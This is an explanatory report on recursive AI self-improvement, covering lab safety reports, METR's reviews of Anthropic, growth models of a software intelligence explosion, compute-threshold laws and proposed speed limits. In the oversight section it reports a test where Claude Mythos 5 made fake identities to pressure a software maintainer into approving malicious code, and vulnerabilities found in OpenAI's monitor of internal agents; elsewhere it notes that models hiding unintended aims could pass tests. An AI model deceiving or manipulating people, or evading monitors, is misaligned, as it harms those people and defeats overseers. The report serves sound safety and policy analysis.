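Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. It also reports that AI is automating some components of the research while humans remain involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Scores on the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. Similarly, a larger training run probably explains most of the Mythos jump.

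AI can write most of a company's code and hardly change its pace, for the same reason that slow tests held back the self-rewriting agents. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, because planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results take as long as before. The share of code that AI writes is high at both companies, but it is a poor measure of a research loop's strength.

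In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported his comments the same day in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements may not contradict each other. Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI helping to build its successors (the "any feedback" definition), while the October report was about whether the whole process had become faster. AI could contribute heavily to each gain while the overall pace stays the same, if the problems are also getting harder. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, since the report concerned a finished model and Kavukcuoglu may have had newer work in mind.

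Incentives may also explain some of the difference. A company has reason to avoid saying in a safety report that AI is accelerating its research, because that would invite demands for more precautions, while a senior figure giving an interview may want to sound impressive. Neither statement came with the data an outsider would need to check it, and nobody has published an assessment of Google DeepMind comparable to METR's.

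The Google DeepMind finding weakens the idea that current AI tools inevitably double a laboratory's progress. Anthropic may have better models for research, may use them more heavily, or may have started from a slower trend. If the slower starting trend matters most, the two companies are more alike than they appear in their reports.

### Whether AI can choose the experiments

For a long time, the standard objection to claims about automated research was that AI could write code but lacked "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. *METR*, a reference page on the organisation, describes a test in which Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights on an unpublished machine-learning problem, compared with two for Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to do the same. But the model supported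 the objection in other ways, because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested too few hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill directly in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Every model is paired with the same coding agent so that coding ability isn't mistaken for research ability. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts.

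The efficiency of models on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Projecting that rate backwards suggests that the best model in December 2025 was about a quarter as efficient as the best expert attempt, and that models caught up around the middle of 2026.

Cotra's calculation would change if this advantage carried over in full to Anthropic's own research. Each chip used for experiments would do the work of 2.3 chips, so algorithms would improve 1.5 times as fast even if researchers worked no faster. Tripling the rate of improvement would then take a labour speed-up of about four times instead of nine.

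The results are unlikely to transfer fully, though. The experts worked on unfamiliar tasks, while Anthropic's researchers have spent years on their own problems and know a great deal that nobody has written down. There were also only eight tasks, and each had to end in something that Jaffe and Sherburn could score, which rules out some of the hardest decisions in research. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that choosing experiments will remain a human job.

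### Why scores may run ahead of the work

METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear way to tell whether a model has reached it. METR says the link between performance on these tasks and broader abilities is uncertain.

Progress on these tasks is likely to be faster than on others. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and rewards are easiest to produce where a computer can check the answer. Companies can therefore train most heavily on the same kinds of task that make good benchmarks. Benchmark designers also leave out work they can't score. The growth rate of models' index scores could double while their judgement about which product to build, or whether a colleague's argument is sound, improves no faster than before.

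METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. When every new model scores near 100% on a test, the scores can hide real improvement.

Revenue is one rough measure that doesn't depend on a scoring program. Todd found that combined revenue at frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Most of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold. The revenue figures were therefore not yet evidence that either company's models had started to improve faster.

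The quality of feedback varies widely within the research loop. An agent can run a test suite and find out within seconds whether its code works. A small training run takes hours or days, but it produces a numerical result, which researchers can often use with scaling laws to estimate how a change will perform in a larger model. An agent can make thousands of such attempts and learn from every failure.

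Research judgement gets almost no comparable feedback. A laboratory that chooses a new way to train its models may wait a year to find out whether the choice was wise, and it never sees how the alternative would have turned out. If it makes four such choices a year, it has 20 examples after five years, all from different circumstances. People also learn this kind of judgement slowly, but the shortage of examples is a bigger problem when the aim is to train a successor model on them.

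Safety research depends heavily on judgements of this sort. A researcher can measure whether a change to the training code makes it faster. It is much harder to measure whether a model has acquired aims that its developers didn't intend, because a model that hides such aims will pass many of the obvious tests. AI may therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research. If capabilities research went twice as fast and safety research only 1.2 times as fast, a year would bring what used to take 24 months in capabilities and about 14 months in safety. Well-aligned models could still find new safety methods, as Favaro and Clark hope, but that depends on people being able to recognise a good method when a model proposes one.

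### Whether testing and oversight keep pace

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how quickly the evidence for low risk became harder to provide.

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey that had a small sample and overly coarse questions, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic focused on full automation and missed the danger of AI substantially accelerating research before that point.

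METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. Such evidence is reasonable for judging an old model but much less useful for a new one, because it becomes available only after people have been using the model for a while. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

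In August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, noted that the company was noticeably less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had saturated. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace.

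According to Brinsa, the version METR read put the central estimate of the acceleration at just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close to two Anthropic thought the acceleration was.

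In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Based on the later assessment, Cotra believes that Anthropic has crossed it.

METR published this review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it concerned. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic would have made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in seven months. To fix this delay, evaluators have to test faster or start before the model is in use, because doing the same tests more carefully won't shorten it.

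Anthropic took a step in the second direction in October, when it gave METR employee-level access to its models, according to a Reuters report that Brinsa lists. If METR can use a new model as soon as Anthropic's staff can, it no longer has to wait for a public release before starting work.

Even with faster access to models, testers still have to work out what to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models. Testers need tasks that take a skilled person days or weeks, and they have to pay people to attempt those tasks for comparison. By the time they collect enough results, a newer model may be too capable for the test to measure.

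Oversight inside the companies also has gaps. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Bot Mutiny also relays Anthropic's account of a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of harm outside the test, but the model targeted human approval of code, which is one of the main checks in a research loop.

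Safety researchers also need enough compute to keep up with the models they study. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

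## Growth models of a fully automated AI laboratory

People still do part of the research at the leading AI companies. If AI did all of it, progress might keep speeding up even without more chips, or it might settle at a new pace or slow down again. Economists and AI researchers have built several models to work out which is most likely.

In these models, better AI does more research, which produces better AI, but new ideas also get harder to find. If the feedback from better AI outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, progress keeps accelerating without any more people or computing power. The research organisation Forethought calls this a "software intelligence explosion".

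### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ, the amount A improves in a year, depends on the amount of research labour and on how high A already is.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose A is 100 and Ȧ is 10, so efficiency is growing by 10% a year, and the elasticity of Ȧ to A is 0.5. By the time A has quadrupled to 400, Ȧ has only doubled to 20, and growth has slowed to 5% a year. An elasticity of 1 would keep growth at 10%, and a higher one would make it speed up. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this elasticity is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

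The next step adds AI. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine capability, C, and more capable AI then helps to improve the algorithms. This creates a second route from A to Ȧ, and its strength is the product of the elasticities along it. With labour and compute fixed, progress accelerates if

(elasticity of Ȧ to A) + (elasticity of Ȧ to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

Suppose the first term is 0.5, a 1% rise in efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up improvement by 0.9%. The AI route then contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the sum is 1.22, so progress accelerates. If the AI route contributed only 0.3, the sum would be 0.8 and growth would gradually slow. Growth could slow in this way even in a laboratory with no human researchers, so full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion.

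### What one index point is worth

To estimate how close AI companies are to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1.

The first factor is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are assumed to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. The last factor is how strongly capability responds to effective compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold, or about 4.5 points per doubling.

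The middle factor, how much one extra index point adds to research productivity, has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. They assume that the older model gave no speedup and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. A gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold.

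The 9% average is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate these speedups and labour is only one part of research. If labour has a weight of one half, a fourfold gain in labour doubles research effort, which is about 4% per point. But the recent effect could be much larger than the average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the scale and on which improvements count. With tenfold progress and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. With 2.5-fold progress, it rises to about 18%. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but using a different published estimate would reverse it.

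### Doublings of software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), frame the question in terms of r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software "doubles" when the same chips can do twice as much research, whether by running twice as many copies of the AI or a better AI.

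In a fully automated laboratory with fixed chips, a doubling of software doubles the workforce. The next doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much work, so compared with the last one it takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long. At r = 1.2, the work grows 1.78-fold while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. At r = 0.8, the work grows 2.38-fold and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the two cases soon separate:

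| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth doubling takes | 11 days | 4.8 months |
| First ten doublings take | 6.3 months | 25 months |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times add up to no more than 9.2 months, however many doublings there are, so the formula implies infinitely good software within a year, though in reality some limit would stop it. At r = 0.8, progress slows, but software still becomes more than 100 times as good in the first year. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues that growth can fall well short of explosive and still matter a great deal.

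This simple formula assumes that twice as many researchers work twice as fast. In practice, they duplicate one another's work and have to share chips. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), assume that doubling the workforce raises the pace of research by only about 23%. Each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last at r = 1.2, and 1.05 times as long at r = 0.8. The first ten doublings take 8.6 months at r = 1.2 and 12.8 months at r = 0.8, so an explosion and a fizzle could look much alike over the first year.

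### Where the estimates of r come from

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that r is usually estimated by comparing how fast algorithms improved in the past with how fast research inputs grew. For image recognition, this gives an r of about 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4 for current AI software, and between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips stops growing.

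Davidson and Houlden start from the image-recognition figure of 1.4 and adjust it in five steps. They double it to 2.8 because better training methods also make AI more capable, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because some ideas will already be used up by the time AI takes over the research.

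Each step is plausible, but none was measured in a language-model laboratory. Without the first doubling, the remaining adjustments give 0.6 instead of 1.2, and the model predicts that progress will slow down instead of leading to an explosion.

### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden also estimate how large the explosion would be. They imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but their formula predicts that software progress becomes only about 15 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and experiments still need chips. After considering surveys and other methods, they choose a range of 2 to 32 times for the speed-up, with a median of 8.

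They then ran a simulation many times with different values for this initial speedup, for r and for the distance to the limits of software. It gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of overall AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. A year of overall progress here means a year at the recent pace, half of which they attribute to growing compute. Since the simulation holds compute fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

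Most of the three-year result seems to come from the initial speedup. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. The full simulation gives about the same result at the median settings. Progress accelerates at first, but the model steadily lowers r as software approaches its limits. A starting value of 1.2 falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits.

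The evidence for the initial speedup is thin. One source is a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of the speedup in overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Estimates of the distance to the limits are even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, then guess how much better than a brain a learning system could be. They arrive at a range of 6 to 16 successive tenfold improvements. They say that guesswork strongly influences the results and that they put little faith in the exact numbers.

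The forecast also assumes that the company never pauses to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks. It therefore describes how fast a company could progress if it left out most human oversight. A company that reviewed each new model would progress more slowly with the same technology.

### More copies or better ones

Measuring software with one number implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute can do on tasks AI can already handle. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can handle. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

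If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit research output. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how far progress on some tasks can make up for a lack of it on others, automating half the tasks can raise output at most about sixfold, however many copies of the AI are running. Automating 90% of the tasks raises that limit to about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same compute must cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

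Tadepalli calculates one return for capability and one for efficiency, both of which have to exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations. The result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress, which is unknown. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

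The 49% is probably too high for a company with fixed chips, because the model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments. The capability estimate also relies on METR's measurements of task length, which have become unreliable for the best models. But the model shows that an explosion can start before AI has taken over all of the research. In the model, people always keep a few tasks, but progress still accelerates if the share of those tasks shrinks quickly enough. A company that waited for full automation before taking precautions could therefore act too late.

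### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold with a reproduction number, much like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. χ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system, since some is lost, for example because nobody has time to test an idea. σ is how much harder each gain makes the next one. With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 1.25, R is 1.2. A small improvement then leads to larger ones in later generations, whereas its effect would fade if R were below 1.

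R can rise above 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. Near the threshold, the effect of a small improvement grows at a yearly rate of roughly

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

where v is the pace of progress and τ is the delay, in years, before an improvement starts to help with research. At R = 1 this rate is zero, and it rises smoothly from there, so nothing dramatic happens at the crossing. Suppose vσ is 0.5, the delay is six months and R is 1.1. The effect grows by about 4% a year and takes some 18 years to double. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is far too imprecise to reveal a change that small.

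Fast progress is equally poor evidence that R is above 1. In the simplest version of the model, doubling a company's research budget speeds up progress without changing R, because the company also uses up the easy ideas faster. Finding R would require measuring how much each new model helps build the next and how quickly the work is getting harder.

The delay also means that the effect of an improvement can grow at most R-fold in each development cycle, however quickly the research goes. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect can at most double every six months.

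Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. The model places "AGI" (broadly competent AI) halfway to an assumed limit on capability and "ASI" (far more capable AI) 80% of the way. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure chosen to match expert surveys.

| Highest value of R | Years until AGI | Further years until ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
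| 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

These aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ, and Burtsev chose the strengths to produce different patterns. But they suggest that the loop's effect doesn't appear suddenly at the threshold, R = 1. A loop that barely passes the threshold greatly shortens the wait for ASI, and one that stays far below it still shortens the wait by decades. The second interval also shrinks much more than the first, so people could reach AGI only somewhat sooner and then have far less time to prepare for what follows.

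R can also exceed 1 for an industry even when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. Their combined R is 1.1, but neither company could discover this from its own records.

### Compute, data and judgement

If the number of chips is fixed, adding AI researchers leaves less compute for each one's experiments. As in Cotra's calculation, how much the extra labour speeds up research depends on the weight given to compute. With a weight of one half, 100 times the labour makes research 10 times as fast, and with a weight of two thirds, only 4.6 times. Cunningham and colleagues call the best attempt to estimate this relationship inconclusive.

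Past progress is a poor guide because compute grew so quickly that researchers may have received credit for improvements that more chips made possible. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, and that AI could design experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. Davidson and Houlden add evidence from interviews in which AI researchers thought that having only a tenth of their compute would slow them by just 40%. That implies a weight for compute of about 0.2, well within the range that would allow an intelligence explosion. But these are guesses about a situation the researchers hadn't experienced, and the largest models still need large-scale tests.

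Training time is a related obstacle, since a new model can take months to train. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, it could train three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. When Davidson and Houlden included this in their simulation, the results hardly changed.

**Data** could also run short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that a shortage of data or compute could slow software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering web text probably gives a one-time gain. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning are more promising because AI could write many of them, but only in fields where the answers can be checked.

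Human judgement matters if AI speeds up some parts of the research and not others. The parts that AI can't improve soon hold back the rest, so the acceleration may be only temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing code run faster, and less with choosing a new model design.

In a small METR experiment that fits this pattern, an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It found improvements cheaply at first but had nearly stopped finding them by the time the run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding more, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agent's results come from a single run on one task, and better models may well go further, but the experiment shows the risk of extrapolating from an agent's first successes.

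### Improvements that work only at scale

All of these estimates depend on separating algorithmic progress from growth in compute, which may not be possible. Researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly. They usually measure the growth in capability, subtract the part they expect from extra compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms.

This works if a better algorithm gives the same proportional gain at every scale, but according to research by Hans Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the gain varies with scale. Progress in the main stage of training has been about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 8-fold and 98-fold.

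Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute and capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

Because of the minimum, better algorithms help only up to the level that the available compute can use. Suppose A and T are both 100, so C is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, doubling T alone raises C to 20,000, and doubling both raises C to 40,000. The usual method would attribute half of this fourfold gain to algorithms and half to compute, even though the better algorithms would not have raised C without the extra compute.

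Self-improvement then becomes hard to separate from scaling. An AI system might discover an excellent algorithm whose benefits appear only after the company builds a larger data centre. If much of past progress worked this way, its speed is weak evidence of what an automated laboratory could do with fixed chips, and estimates of r based on that speed are too high.

A good counterargument is that companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning to build larger models. A laboratory that couldn't get more chips would have strong reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the ones it has, as university researchers already do. An experiment could help settle this by giving AI researchers a fixed, fairly small amount of compute and measuring how long they keep finding improvements.

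### Adding chips and money

Assuming a fixed number of chips makes the models simpler, but a company with rapidly improving AI would probably buy more. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. It can also help design the chips.

In Cunningham and colleagues' wider model, these economic loops add to the software loop. Their estimate of 9% per index point puts the software loop at about 0.59, below the threshold of 1. If each index point also raised the amount a company could spend on training compute by 7%, this would add about 0.46 (0.07 × 6.5), and the two loops together would just pass the threshold. The true percentage for spending is unknown, partly because AI companies still get much of their money from investors betting on future products.

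*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models this interaction across the economy. Progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a "singularity", where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as automation keeps spreading quickly enough.

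No real economy will grow infinitely fast, so the singularity is better understood as the point where the model stops applying. A more useful result is that small contributions from several fields can make up for a weak software loop. But the economic loops are slower because chip factories and data centres take years to build. Other people can also see them being built.

### Sudden gains, gradual gains and fizzles

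A sudden gain doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, a laboratory that suddenly made software progress eight times as fast would get about 2.4 years of overall progress in the first year even if r stayed at 0.8, and progress would then slow. The people overseeing the laboratory might be unable to tell the first few months from the start of an explosion.

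Fitting ten years of progress into one is much harder. It requires r to stay above 1 for a long time, which is possible only if software is still very far from its limits. A large initial speedup and short development cycles would also help. If any of these is missing, the burst is likely to end sooner.

Gradual gains are more likely if automation arrives in stages. If AI speeds up research twofold now and three- or fourfold later, the company will have used up many of the easy improvements before AI can do all of the work. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their main simulation overestimates the explosion for this reason. Anthropic's doubled pace suggests that some of this is already happening. A loop only slightly above the threshold would also produce a gradual rise, at least at first.

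A true fizzle requires both a weak feedback loop and a small initial speedup. If full automation only doubled the pace of software progress, and r were 0.8, the first year would bring about 0.85 years of progress at the recent overall rate. The laboratory would progress more slowly than before because it would no longer benefit from growing compute. A company in that position would gain more from new chips than from its automated researchers.

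### Narrow and broad capability

A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not make AI much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research for the acceleration to continue.

Suppose the feedback elasticities for narrow capability add up to 1.2, so the algorithms improve faster and faster. Each improvement might still add less to broad capability than the last, perhaps because medicine or law needs data that a laboratory can't generate. The model represents this with an extra term, which is negative when the benefit is shrinking. If that term is −0.3, the total for broad capability is only 0.9, and progress in medicine and law would slow down while AI research accelerated.

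Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid gains in software, games and mathematics and slower ones in messier fields. This fits the smaller loops, where models improved most on tasks whose results could be checked. A narrow acceleration would also favour capabilities research over safety research, which depends more on judgements that are hard to check.

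A narrow acceleration might also turn into a broad one with little warning. While trying to raise benchmark scores, an automated laboratory could discover a method that lets models learn new tasks from very few examples, or keep learning while people use them. The shortage of data in medicine or law would then matter much less, and abilities that had been improving slowly could start to catch up.

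## Limits on compute and limits on speed: rules for the two routes

Laws on advanced AI mostly regulate scaling. They apply to a model once its training uses more than a set amount of compute. Self-improvement can make a model more capable without extra training compute, so AI companies, researchers and some governments have proposed rules that limit how quickly AI may improve AI.

### What outsiders can see

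A large training run is hard to hide. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on chips like Nvidia's H100, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run would take 64,000 chips 90 days. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 90 megawatts, about as much as 75,000 American homes. Chip suppliers and power companies know about an installation of that size, and other governments can look for it on satellite images.

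A self-improvement loop can run on chips the company already has. It may use a lot of compute, but from outside, a data centre running AI systems that do research looks much the same as one answering customers' questions.

Outsiders may also see the results late. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article from around the launch of GPT-5, reported that most researchers it spoke to thought companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Companies gained too much from showing investors their best work to keep it secret. Davidson warned in the same article that this could change once internal models drove most of the research, because a company would then have reason to keep its best model from rivals.

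### Compute thresholds and efficiency

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. SB 53 places the heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

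These laws use compute to decide which developers must do extra safety work, and none of them bans training above the threshold. This is practical because a company can calculate its training compute before there is a model to test.

Some of the compute used in a self-improvement loop counts towards these totals. The EU includes compute for fine-tuning and for generating training data, and California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But California doesn't count the experiments that led to a better training method. A better scaffold also adds nothing to the total, even if it makes the model much more useful.

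Efficiency gains are a bigger problem. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^26 training operations before it can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, so California's law covers it. An AI system then discovers a training method that is three times as efficient. The next developer needs only

2 × 10^26 / 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^25

operations for the same ability. That is below California's threshold, though still above the EU's. The run also needs 21,000 chips instead of 64,000, so more companies can afford it.

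If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a threefold gain takes about 14 months. If they improve three times as fast, the top of Cotra's range for Anthropic, it takes less than five months. Getting below the European threshold would require a 20-fold gain, which would take more than three years at the slower rate and 13 months at the faster one.

The leading companies will probably stay above the thresholds, because they will use efficiency gains to build better models. But if one of them trains its next model with another 2 × 10^26 operations, its effective compute has tripled while the legal total is unchanged. The thresholds still identify the leading companies, but they are a poor guide to how capable those companies' models are.

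A regulator could lower the threshold as efficiency rises, but it would need to know how fast efficiency is rising, and published estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. After two years, the regulator would have to divide the threshold by about 2 under the lowest estimate and by 100 under the highest. Companies have better figures, but Anthropic removed its estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's public report.

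Another option is to cap the compute a company may spend on AI research. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project prefers this approach (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). A cap would slow a self-improvement loop directly, since experiments need chips, but it would become less effective as AI learned to get more out of each experiment. Inspectors would also have to separate research compute from compute for customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists systems for classifying compute this way among those that companies still need to develop.

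### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's warning threshold for automated research is reached when AI doubles the company's rate of progress. This measure is closer to the actual danger than a count of operations, but it is hard to calculate. On METR's central figures, Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one and would be about 1.2 times without AI. AI's effect is 1.9 if the whole acceleration is counted, 1.7 if only AI's share of the extra progress is counted, and 1.6 if the actual pace is divided by the pace without AI. Anthropic could therefore be close to its threshold or well short of it, depending on which method it uses.

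The threshold is also slow to trigger, because a company may improve its models at the doubled pace for months before it is confident that the pace has doubled. The company also has a commercial interest in what it concludes.

OpenAI rates its models on several dangerous abilities, including self-improvement. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework defined "High" self-improvement ability as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", required either an AI scientist better than any human or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

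In November 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had received the High rating but GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, had not. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) said Astra was the first released model to receive that rating.

OpenAI's High rating depends on judging how much an assistant is worth, which people do badly. The speed measure for Critical has a worse problem, because spending three months confirming a fivefold speedup would allow 15 months' worth of progress at the old pace. A doubled pace would reach Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold one.

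A high rating doesn't necessarily prevent a release either. OpenAI rated both new models Critical for cybersecurity and released them anyway. The ratings determine which safeguards the company considers necessary, and outsiders have to trust that the safeguards are good enough.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies.

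Amodei also proposed a speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei sees self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI that writes routine code to AI that builds its successor without people, and says the rule is meant to draw a line somewhere between the two.

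Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said this could grow over time.

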